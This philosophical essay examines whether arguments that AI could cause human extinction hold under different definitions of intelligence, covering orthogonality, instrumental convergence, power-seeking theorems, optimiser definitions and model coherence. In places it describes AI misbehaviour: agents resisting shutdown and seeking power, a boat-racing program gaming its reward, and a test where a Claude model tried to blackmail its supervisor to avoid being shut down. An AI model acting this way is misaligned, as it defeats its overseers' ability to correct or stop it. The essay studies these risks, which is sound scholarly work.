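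An agent might keep using resources even if its goal is modest. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as checking didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

However, Bostrom says only that many agents are likely to pursue these means. He notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology or has equally powerful rivals. Similarly, nearly everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks, because they might go to prison and they care about other things. A catastrophe requires an AI that would achieve its goals better by taking power from people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes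 that version.

Müller and Cannon's two premises leave out instrumental convergence, which the argument needs as well as orthogonality. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts with instrumental convergence and lists orthogonality as a further premise in the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. Without orthogonality, one could hope that any AI clever enough to gain great power would also use it well.

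### Mixing the definitions, or using general intelligence throughout

Müller and Cannon accept both premises if each is read with the definition of intelligence that suits it. They take the first to be about general intelligence, as in an agent like us but cleverer, and the second to be about instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal without questioning it.

If the argument's two premises define intelligence differently, its conclusion doesn't follow even if both are true. For example, people can have any motive however skilled they are with a scalpel, but it doesn't follow that a good doctor can, if caring about patients is part of being a good doctor. General intelligence might likewise include something that rules out murderous goals.

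Using general intelligence in both premises removes the inconsistency, but Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder why they do it, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the premise could say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, would not do so, would never change them, or would change them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes do reflect, change their goals and act accordingly, so the premise needs substantial new arguments.

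The human evidence is weaker than it looks because it shows that intelligent agents can change their goals, while Bostrom needs only the possibility of an agent that doesn't. Many intelligent people have thought hard about their goals and kept bad ones. Müller and Cannon interpret the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's.

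### How would a Go program think beyond the board?

The remaining option is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon grant that superhuman instrumental intelligence is possible and count DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero as existing examples. But these programs threaten nobody, and Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for them to become a threat. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like, so it is unclear how it could begin to take anything else into account.

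The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a computer whose goal is to maximise its chess performance. It works out that it would benefit from more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival. In Müller and Cannon's retelling, it might even decide that killing everyone was the safest plan. They object that this computer has stepped outside the game to look at the wider situation, which they consider a mark of general intelligence. If it can do that, they see no reason why it should stop before asking whether its goal is a good one. They illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and much improved AlphaGo. The argument for catastrophe seems to allow it some thoughts and deny it others:

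| Thoughts it can supposedly have | Thoughts it supposedly can't have |
|---|---|
| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than winning at Go |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal |

The question about the board defeats the argument as applied to a system like Deep Blue. No increase in speed would have led Deep Blue to consider bribery, because its program represented only chess. The question is much easier to answer for a language model, which was never confined to a game because its training text covers banks, power stations and people as well as board games.

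The rest of the objection confuses how wide a range of problems a system can handle with whether it questions its final goals. Müller and Cannon's own analogy shows that a system can handle a wide range of problems without questioning its final goals. They say that a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general keeps redefining the problem and may choose to lose a battle in order to win the war. But although the general takes a very wide view and gives up lesser goals when necessary, she never reconsiders her final goal of winning the war.

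Instrumental intelligence can be general. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon cite as an example of an instrumental definition, requires success in a wide range of environments.

### Understanding ethics without caring about it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He struggles to think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal.

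Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about ethics, since people can. But a thought can be "accessible" to an agent in the sense that the agent can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the agent can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could easily consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from concluding that the claim is true.

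Whether a Go-playing AI would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the AI would correctly reject the claim, other things being equal. If it means "reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering", the AI could accept the claim and still not care. Similarly, a historian can explain what a medieval code of honour required without feeling bound by it.

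Häggström also argues that an AI that reflected on its final goal would usually keep it. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers switching to the protection of ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by its present standard, the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and only a million by switching, it will not switch. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children, even if they would be contented afterwards, because they judge the offer by what they care about now.

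The same standard can sometimes favour changing the goal. In another of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the captive rewrites its goal. Bostrom describes more ordinary cases, such as an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it in a deal.

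This reasoning applies only to an AI with a stable final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip-making AI could not discover that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He admits this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible.

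People do not obviously have such goals. Häggström attributes this to our confusion about what we want, but it could instead be typical of minds that learn their values gradually. Müller raised a related problem when readers challenged the paper in an online forum. He said that anyone who relies on instrumental intelligence needs to explain in more detail what it would be in the machines we are creating, because the standard theory of rational choice is not enough. This is a fair demand, and Häggström's paperclip-maker example does not meet it.

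### What moral realism would change

Müller and Cannon's view would be more plausible if there were objective facts about right and wrong, as moral realists believe. Häggström points out that it would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover these facts, and that knowing them would make it act on them. He calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. The conditions may not be independent, but the combination can't be more likely than its least likely part.

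Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an AI might plan superbly but lack some ability needed to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could plan his week very efficiently by scheduling all his painful appointments for Tuesday. This defence relies on the instrumental definition. If superintelligence also requires outperforming people at ethics, an AI without moral understanding would not qualify, though it could be just as dangerous.

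Müller and Cannon consider repairing the argument with the opposite view, that no goal is better than any other. Reflection would then give no reason to prefer one goal to another, so even a general intelligence could have any goal. They think anyone who relies on this view should say so and defend it. They add that such a person could call extinction a risk only according to their own ethics and could not even discuss the matter with someone who disagreed. Häggström, who is sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses ethical positions almost every day.

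Müller was more tentative in the online discussion than in the paper. He said that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that an agent might need some fixed goals to judge anything at all. He also wondered whether the argument contained a hidden assumption about whether a machine's reflection on its goals would resemble human moral reflection. This matters for his own side too, because a machine's ability to reflect would not protect us if its reflection led it in a different direction from ours.

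Human-like moral reflection might not protect us either. Häggström cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the objectively right thing is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate that view.

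Häggström concludes that the Tall Order lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because we can't be sure the Tall Order is true. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%, for reasons that go well beyond this argument.

### Would a truly intelligent machine know what we mean?

Melanie Mitchell attacks a different part of the argument in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), a response to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* warns that a machine might pursue its instructions with disastrous results. She says discussions of superhuman AI suffer from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". Russell defends his concerns in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book.

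The two later debated the question on the Munk Debates podcast. Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense, she said, and should not be called superhuman. Russell replied that powerful AI systems could have harmful goals as well as helpful ones, and that specifying everything we consider good in a single objective is very difficult.

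Mitchell has a good answer to stories in which an AI takes an order too literally, as in the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Current language models are usually good at working out what people mean, including what they leave unsaid. But a system can understand what we intended without doing it, just as a tax adviser who uses a loophole often knows what the lawmakers wanted.

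For Mitchell's claim to remove the danger, "truly intelligent" would have to include *doing* what we mean. That is a possible use of the word, and perhaps closer to everyday usage than Bostrom's. But Russell could then restate his concern as being about machines that are extremely capable but not "truly intelligent", and the new definition wouldn't make such machines less likely.

Understanding does make the problem easier in one respect. Engineers who tried to define human welfare in code would almost certainly forget something important. If a machine already understands people, engineers can instead try to train it to do what people mean. Its understanding will help, provided the training gives it that goal.

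### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. He adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't cover how easy any particular combination would be to build. Readers can easily miss this, partly because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Any level of medical skill could go with a wish to murder patients, but we can't infer from this how many doctors are murderers. To find out, we would have to look at how people become doctors, and in the case of AI, at how developers train and select their systems.

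Bostrom's one claim about likelihood is that a simple goal such as calculating pi is probably easier to build into an AI than human values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal in code. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models are different because they learn from human writing, which contains values as well as facts, and select answers that are both correct and acceptable to people. According to Heylighen, a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

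Heylighen also doubts that a machine obsessed with one goal could be very intelligent. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and countless other things, as well as how its solutions affect one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but allows rust. No physically possible computer could check all the combinations. Humans and other animals cope because they have many separate and often conflicting values, which quickly direct their attention to what is relevant.

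These points make the paperclip story less convincing as a forecast, but they don't rule out harmful goals. Human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a model that can write a convincing speech for a villain has learned about values it does not normally act on. Heylighen acknowledges that systems trained by reward sometimes exploit loopholes in the measure of success. The argument about obstacles is also too strong, because armies win wars without being able to list everything that might go wrong.

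*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent system could have the goal of making paperclips, but doubts that competition between self-improving systems would favour one. Such a system would have to keep the same idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, while competing with rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable. The essay predicts that the winners would value intelligence for its own sake, but admits that a system with a stupid goal might win first and then shut out all competitors.

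If the essay is right, intelligence and goals are related, but not in a way that helps us. An AI that valued only greater intelligence might want our land and electricity as much as one that valued only paperclips. According to the essay, its conclusion does not guarantee safety.

### Does an intelligence explosion need a single scale?

The first premise of the argument for catastrophe also depends on what "intelligence" means. The statistician I. J. Good gave one reason to expect superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent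 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

The philosopher David Chalmers made the argument more exact in *The Singularity* (2010). He expects human-level AI to lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His crucial assumption, the "proportionality thesis", is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

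Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, starting from the human level. The 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as people. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation will be more than about 21% above the human level.

Calculations like these require a number for intelligence. Chalmers admits that his argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. He also notes that an argument that works on one scale will almost certainly fail if the scale is changed, for example to a logarithmic one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's nonlinear model implies that no single number can correctly combine a system's strengths and weaknesses. If so, "100 times as intelligent" may not mean anything.

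Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires three things:

- A capacity *G* that amplifies itself, so that a system with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*.
- The ability to create a system with more *G* than we have.
- A capacity *H* that we care about, which rises with *G*.

For example, *G* could be programming ability and *H* could be some kind of reasoning. Suppose people score 100 for programming and can build a system that scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as we are, so it can build one that scores at least 121, which is 1.1 times the score of the best system we can build. The next can build one that scores at least 133, and so on. *H* doesn't have to rise at the same rate, as long as a high enough level of *G* guarantees any given level of *H*. It would also be enough if systems with a lot of *G*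 could build systems with a lot of *H*.

This version of the argument needs a scale for programming but not for intelligence in general. Chalmers also measures capacities by behaviour alone, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Searle's and Block's objections therefore don't affect the argument.

An explosion still might not happen. *G* could reach a limit or bring diminishing returns, *H* might not rise with *G*, or something might stop people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or AI systems might choose not to build the next generation, or might prevent others from building it.

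Heylighen expects diminishing returns because a machine can't learn much about the outside world by rewriting its own program. This objection is stronger in fields where testing is slow. A machine can test new software almost immediately, but it would have to wait five years to find out how a drug affects people over that time.

For a catastrophe, *H* would have to be something like the ability to escape human control. Nobody knows how closely that ability correlates with programming ability. Language models that do well on one academic test tend to do well on others, but those tests did not cover deceiving people, running factories or surviving a shutdown attempt. However, the first premise doesn't strictly need an explosion, because a system could become hard to control through ordinary progress.

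### Which versions are valid?

If "can go with any goals" means only that harmful goals are possible, the argument does not establish a serious risk on any definition of intelligence. A stronger version replaces that premise with a claim about likelihood:

1. People will probably build AI systems with general instrumental intelligence that are capable enough to escape human control.
2. If they do, there is a substantial chance that at least one of these systems will have goals that lead it to cause human extinction, and will keep those goals long enough to succeed.
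3. Therefore, there is a substantial chance that AI will cause human extinction.

If the first premise has a probability of 60% and the second describes a chance of 10%, the risk is at least 6%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the conclusion follows without any change in the meaning of "intelligence". The other definitions could go into the same structure:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Valid? | Main thing left to show |
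|---|---|---|
| General in the first premise, instrumental in the second | No | That the other parts of general intelligence, such as moral reflection, would not remove harmful goals |
| General, including moral reasoning, in both | Yes | That a system that understands ethics is reasonably likely to have harmful goals and keep them |
| Narrow instrumental in both | Yes | That a system that considers only its own task could escape human control |
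| General instrumental in both | Yes | That training is reasonably likely to produce harmful goals that last |

The last version is the most promising, because it doesn't require a Go program to discover the outside world or a moral expert to ignore morality. It is also close to Müller and Cannon's own conclusion that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They don't call such a system a superintelligence, but it would fit Bostrom's 2012 definition of intelligence well.

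## Do the safety arguments reach narrow or unintelligent systems?

Some safety researchers avoid disputes about intelligence by talking about optimisation instead. An optimiser is, roughly, something that pushes the world towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points. *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, attributes the risk from AI to optimisation in general rather than to any particular technology or scenario. If that is right, the danger might extend to systems that nobody would call intelligent. How far depends on what counts as an optimiser, and researchers disagree about that too.

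### What counts as an optimiser?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process hits:

Optimisation power in bits = log<sub>2</sub> (possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Eight books can stand on a shelf in 40,320 orders. If someone wants them in alphabetical order and gets it, that result is one in 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. If they get one of the best 315 orders, that is one in 128, or 7 bits.

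Yudkowsky wanted to recognise optimisation from its results, as we can tell from a sorted shelf that someone sorted it. He also required that there be no simpler explanation, so we needn't say that a coin "wants" to land heads just because it always does. He doesn't equate bits of optimisation with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so Deep Blue can be a powerful optimiser at chess without being very intelligent.

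A system can score low on optimization power and still be dangerous. One reader's comment on *Measuring optimization power* imagines an AI whose only goal is to keep a coin from landing heads on its next flip. The coin would land tails half the time anyway, so success counts for only about one bit. The score stays the same even if the AI vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

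Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom even if someone pushes it. So does a growing tree, which recovers from losing a branch. A satellite does not, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit.

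Flint made the definition this wide partly because he doubts that we can always separate the thing that optimises from the thing it acts on. In a tree, for example, no single part optimises the rest. He also wanted to identify systems that could reshape the world, even if they are not agents. A ball won't reshape the world, but Flint suggests comparing it with systems that might on robustness and retargetability. A robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom is more robust, because it can lift the ball over a barrier that would stop the ball alone. The robot is also more retargetable, because a tiny change to its memory could make it carry the ball uphill instead.

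The AI researcher Daniel Filan worried that programmers might build optimisers without realising it. His *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticises the idea that a system optimises something if there is much more of that thing than there would be without the system. By that test, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, because he couldn't earn money without it. He concedes that the cap fails Yudkowsky's test, since it is simpler to describe as a rigid object, but the liver is harder to rule out. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adds that real optimisers can fail the test Filan criticises. For example, if a thermostat has a backup that would take over at once, the room would be just as warm without the thermostat.

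Filan wanted a definition that a programmer could apply by reading the code, without running a possibly dangerous program. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because only its designer did such a search.

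| | Yudkowsky | Flint | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No, because spilt water doesn't return | No |
| Ball in a valley | No, because gravity explains it simply | Yes, weakly | No |
| Growing tree | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Deep Blue playing chess | Yes | Yes, together with the board | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues chose a narrow definition because they were worried that training, which is itself a search, might produce a system that also searches, but for something slightly different. In their example, an AI learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for anything red, and its training performance would be the same either way. If the next maze has blue doors and some red furniture, an AI that learned to look for anything red will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

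The maze program can fail this way even though it can only navigate, but the failure does require a goal that stays the same when the program's surroundings change. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce such goals, but admit that they don't know whether it is necessary or sufficient. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can find its objective simply by reading its parameters.

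### The power-seeking theorem on a small decision tree

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for some of the same means. Some AI researchers dismissed it as projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues showed in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) that a version of the thesis follows from the structure of an agent's choices, without assuming anything about instincts.

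Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle in either the kitchen or the garage. Its reward depends only on which of these three outcomes it reaches. One outcome is worth 10, another 5 and the last 0, and there are six ways to assign these values.

| Off | Kitchen | Garage | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
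| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, only because it leads to more outcomes. If staying on led to 999 rooms and every outcome had a different value, switching off would be best in only one case in a thousand.

The general theorem covers any set of rewards and every way of rearranging them among the states. Roughly, if the options after one move include a copy of the options after another, the first move is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the second. The copy can involve different states, as long as they are connected in the same way. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off gets 1/2 on average, while one that can choose the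 better of two rooms gets 2/3.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the robot cared only about the next moment, it would be no more likely to prefer the hallway than to prefer being off. The option that gives more power can also be a detour. Suppose one road leads straight to two towns, while another passes through a third town and then joins the first road. The second road gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) because it keeps all three towns within reach, but it is the best route only for someone who wants to stay in the third town.

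### Decision-makers that are neither optimal nor general

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that systems can tend to seek power without finding it. Their theorem requires only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that changing some setting redirects it from one kind of outcome to another.

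They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can eat a cherry or an apple. A player who picks the most valuable outcome survives under four of the six assignments of values, like the robot. But the result also covers much simpler players:

- One picks an outcome at random, and so survives two times in three.
- Another has a dial with six settings. It dies on setting 1 and survives on all the others, so five of the six settings lead to survival.
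- A third always dies, whatever the settings. It is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Nobody would call the dial intelligent, since it doesn't learn, plan or even represent the fruit. So the tendency the theorem describes doesn't depend on intelligence, general or otherwise.

But to be dangerous, a system must also be able to bring about the outcomes it selects. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player starts in a room full of traps. One learning program, DQN, explores too poorly to leave that room, so no change to its rewards can send it elsewhere. A better explorer might be able to reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays in the first room because a key there has a higher reward, swapping the two rewards will make it go and get the sword.

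They also distinguish choosing outcomes from choosing actions. Suppose the player will die unless he immediately climbs down a ladder, and the controls offer five actions. If a program presses a button at random, the player dies four times out of five. The program is as retargetable as before, but its targets are buttons rather than later outcomes. Survival becomes the usual result only for a system that can connect its actions to their consequences.

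Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want to be able to train an AI for many different tasks. Generality still matters, because a retargetable program in a small game can seek "power" only within the game, whereas a system that understands computers, money and people can choose among many more outcomes.

### Why the theorems are not forecasts

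Both theorems count the possible settings but don't measure how likely each one is. Most rearrangements of the words in a recipe are nonsense, but most cookbooks make sense because people write recipes with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that rewards that don't encourage bad behaviour may be hard to find.

Thorstad (2024) makes this complaint in more detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an AI moves resources between regions of the universe and cares about some regions more than others. If it cares little about the region where people live, it will drain that region whenever it can achieve more by using the resources elsewhere. But the designers choose how much the AI cares about each region. If they give ours a high weight,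 the same mathematics implies that the AI will bring resources to us. One can reply that designers don't directly set the goals of a modern AI system, and that training might produce the wrong ones. That worry is serious, but it rests on evidence about training rather than on the theorem.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over the world. A robot that prefers being in the kitchen to being switched off doesn't yet have a reason to harm anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could reduce an AI's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. The models also represent their agents as simple reward-maximisers, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents clever enough to defeat us. Müller and Cannon raised a similar objection about their imaginary AlphaGo+++.

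*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the idea predicts much. Without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a doctorate and a fishing boat each open up possibilities that the other doesn't. The idea predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would help it pursue almost any goal. That again limits the argument mostly to very capable systems.

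Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who have estimated the chance that humanity survives AI, suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about an AI's circumstances. If people constantly replaced AI systems and frustrated their goals, those systems would have more reason to resist. The philosophers also cite tests in which real models misbehaved, including one where a version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. Such tests are better evidence of what developers are likely to build than either theorem is, although their designers can make misbehaviour unusually tempting.

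### Do more intelligent systems pursue goals more coherently?

Many arguments for catastrophe assume that a more intelligent AI will pursue its goals more consistently. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, questioned this in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He had volunteers list 60 entities, including AI models, animals, people and organisations. One small group sorted the list by intelligence and another sorted it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals would explain the entity's behaviour. None of them knew his hypothesis. The entities the first group considered more intelligent were generally the ones the second group considered less coherent.

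Sohl-Dickstein recognised that this was a survey of opinion. The judges may have been reacting to something other than coherence. We know far more about the contradictions in a famous person's life than about those in a beetle's. Simple behaviour is also easy to fit with a simple goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An organisation does so many things that no short description of its goals could fit them all.

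The result also depends on the definition of intelligence, because the judges had to rank very different things in a single order. Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's nonlinear model, there may be no correct answer to whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess program or a government department. Under a restrictive definition, many entries would be tied at the bottom. A definition that included effectiveness at reaching goals would also lower the intelligence scores of incoherent entities, which might weaken or reverse the trend. Sohl-Dickstein avoided this by telling his judges to consider an entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity used it.

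Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They ran each AI model repeatedly on the same tasks and divided its error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure is:

Error-incoherence = variance / total error

Two bathroom scales are each tested twice with the same person. The first reads 4 kg too high, then 6 kg too high. Its average error is 5 kg, so its squared bias is 25. Its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is 1/26, or about 4%. The second reads 5 kg too low, then 5 kg too high. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 25, so its error-incoherence is 100%. The scales are about equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction, as an AI with the wrong goal might be.

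Hägele and colleagues tested leading models on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. In every task and with every leading model tested, error-incoherence rose as the model spent longer reasoning or acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy questions, but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone probably won't eliminate incoherence. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

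These experiments are much more informative than the survey because they don't require anyone to rank crows against companies. But a model can have a higher error-incoherence percentage and still behave more consistently overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large one has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%, although the large model's errors are far smaller and vary less. A capable AI could carry out plans very well, and its failures could still be mostly random. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how models fail at the tasks people give them than about whether a model could follow a harmful plan of its own.

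### Dangerous systems with narrow abilities

A system doesn't need many abilities to do something its designers didn't want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average.

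That program contained no information about boats outside the game. Müller and Cannon are right that such a system is unlikely to start reasoning about the wider world, but it could do harm without such reasoning if someone connected it to real equipment. A program that exploited a similar flaw while controlling a power grid could black out a city without representing anything except voltages. This is a real danger, but the damage would probably be limited to what the program's equipment could reach, and engineers could easily switch it off. Nobody has explained how a grid controller would resist an attempt to repair it.

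Specialised models for biology are dangerous in a different way. Some learn from the sequences of proteins or genomes and suggest new ones, which can help researchers develop medicines and vaccines. The same ability might help someone design something harmful. These models have no goals of their own, and many can't hold a conversation. A person has to supply the goal and do the laboratory work, which remains a substantial obstacle. But the possible harm is very large, even though the models would fail every test of general intelligence.

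Weak systems could also do great harm slowly. Cappelen and colleagues allow that fairly weak AI systems could lead to human extinction over hundreds of years. For example, people might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. This scenario is much more speculative than a blackout, and people would have far longer to notice the problem and respond.

### Could many narrow services replace one general agent?

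If the most worrying arguments are about general agents, we might be able to get the benefits of AI without building one. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might search the medical literature, another design molecules and a third plan trials, while people decide which results to use.

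Drexler proposed more than a set of separate tools, because some of the services would develop new services. If no existing service could do a task, the collection could produce a new service that could. The collection would then meet Chollet's standard of being able to acquire new skills, even if no single service did. AI could also speed up AI research without any one system improving itself, since the researchers' tools would improve the next set of tools. Drexler concluded that very high levels of general capability don't require a single agent with its own long-term goals.

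The proposal is a good answer to the claim that broad capability must come with a will of its own, but it is less reassuring about what people will build. Someone running a business would often rather give one instruction to an agent than coordinate twenty services, and an agent can act much faster if it doesn't wait for approval at each step. A general model can also apply what it learned in one subject to another. Since 2019, companies have put most of their effort into general language models and have increasingly sold them as agents. But many of these agents divide their work among specialised tools, so Drexler was partly right about the structure.

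Harmless parts can also be dangerous in combination. Flint gives Drexler's example of a system that identifies faces in photographs, which is neither an agent nor an optimising system. If someone connected it to a camera, a drone and a program that plans routes, the combined system might find one person in a crowd and keep following that person despite obstacles, which would make it an optimising system. Anyone who relies on narrow services for safety therefore has to check how people combine them.

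### Does the danger come from intelligence or from power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically much the same as people thousands of years ago, but accumulated knowledge and technology let them alter the planet's climate. An AI system might likewise be extremely capable but have little power if people limit what it can reach and keep checking what it does.

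Readers of Yudkowsky's post *Measuring optimization power* raised the related problem that optimisation power, as he measures it, can increase without any change in intelligence. One comment imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve things that Einstein couldn't, but we wouldn't call him more intelligent. Another imagines a brilliant AI on a computer with no way to affect the outside world. It would achieve nothing, so it would score nothing on a measure based on results.

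Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar precautions, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it and preparing ways to stop it. These precautions have a big advantage over trying to measure intelligence, because an engineer can check whether a program has a bank password without settling what intelligence is. They also work for narrow systems, since the program that exploits a flaw in its reward can't black out a city if it has no control over the grid.

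The obvious reply is that intelligence is one of the best ways to get power. A capable AI might earn money, find flaws in security software or persuade people to give it access. Turner and colleagues' own mathematics helps make this precise. They describe an agent that could in principle reach any of five final states, but would almost never find two of them by chance. If each state has a random value between 0 and 1, an agent that acts blindly averages 1/2. One that knows how to reach three states averages 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 5/6. The agent gains power by understanding its surroundings better, even though they haven't changed.

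The same calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. If an agent can bring about only one outcome, it gets 1/2 on average however clever it is. Restrictions work as long as they actually leave the agent with few options, but an intelligent agent may find options that the designers missed.

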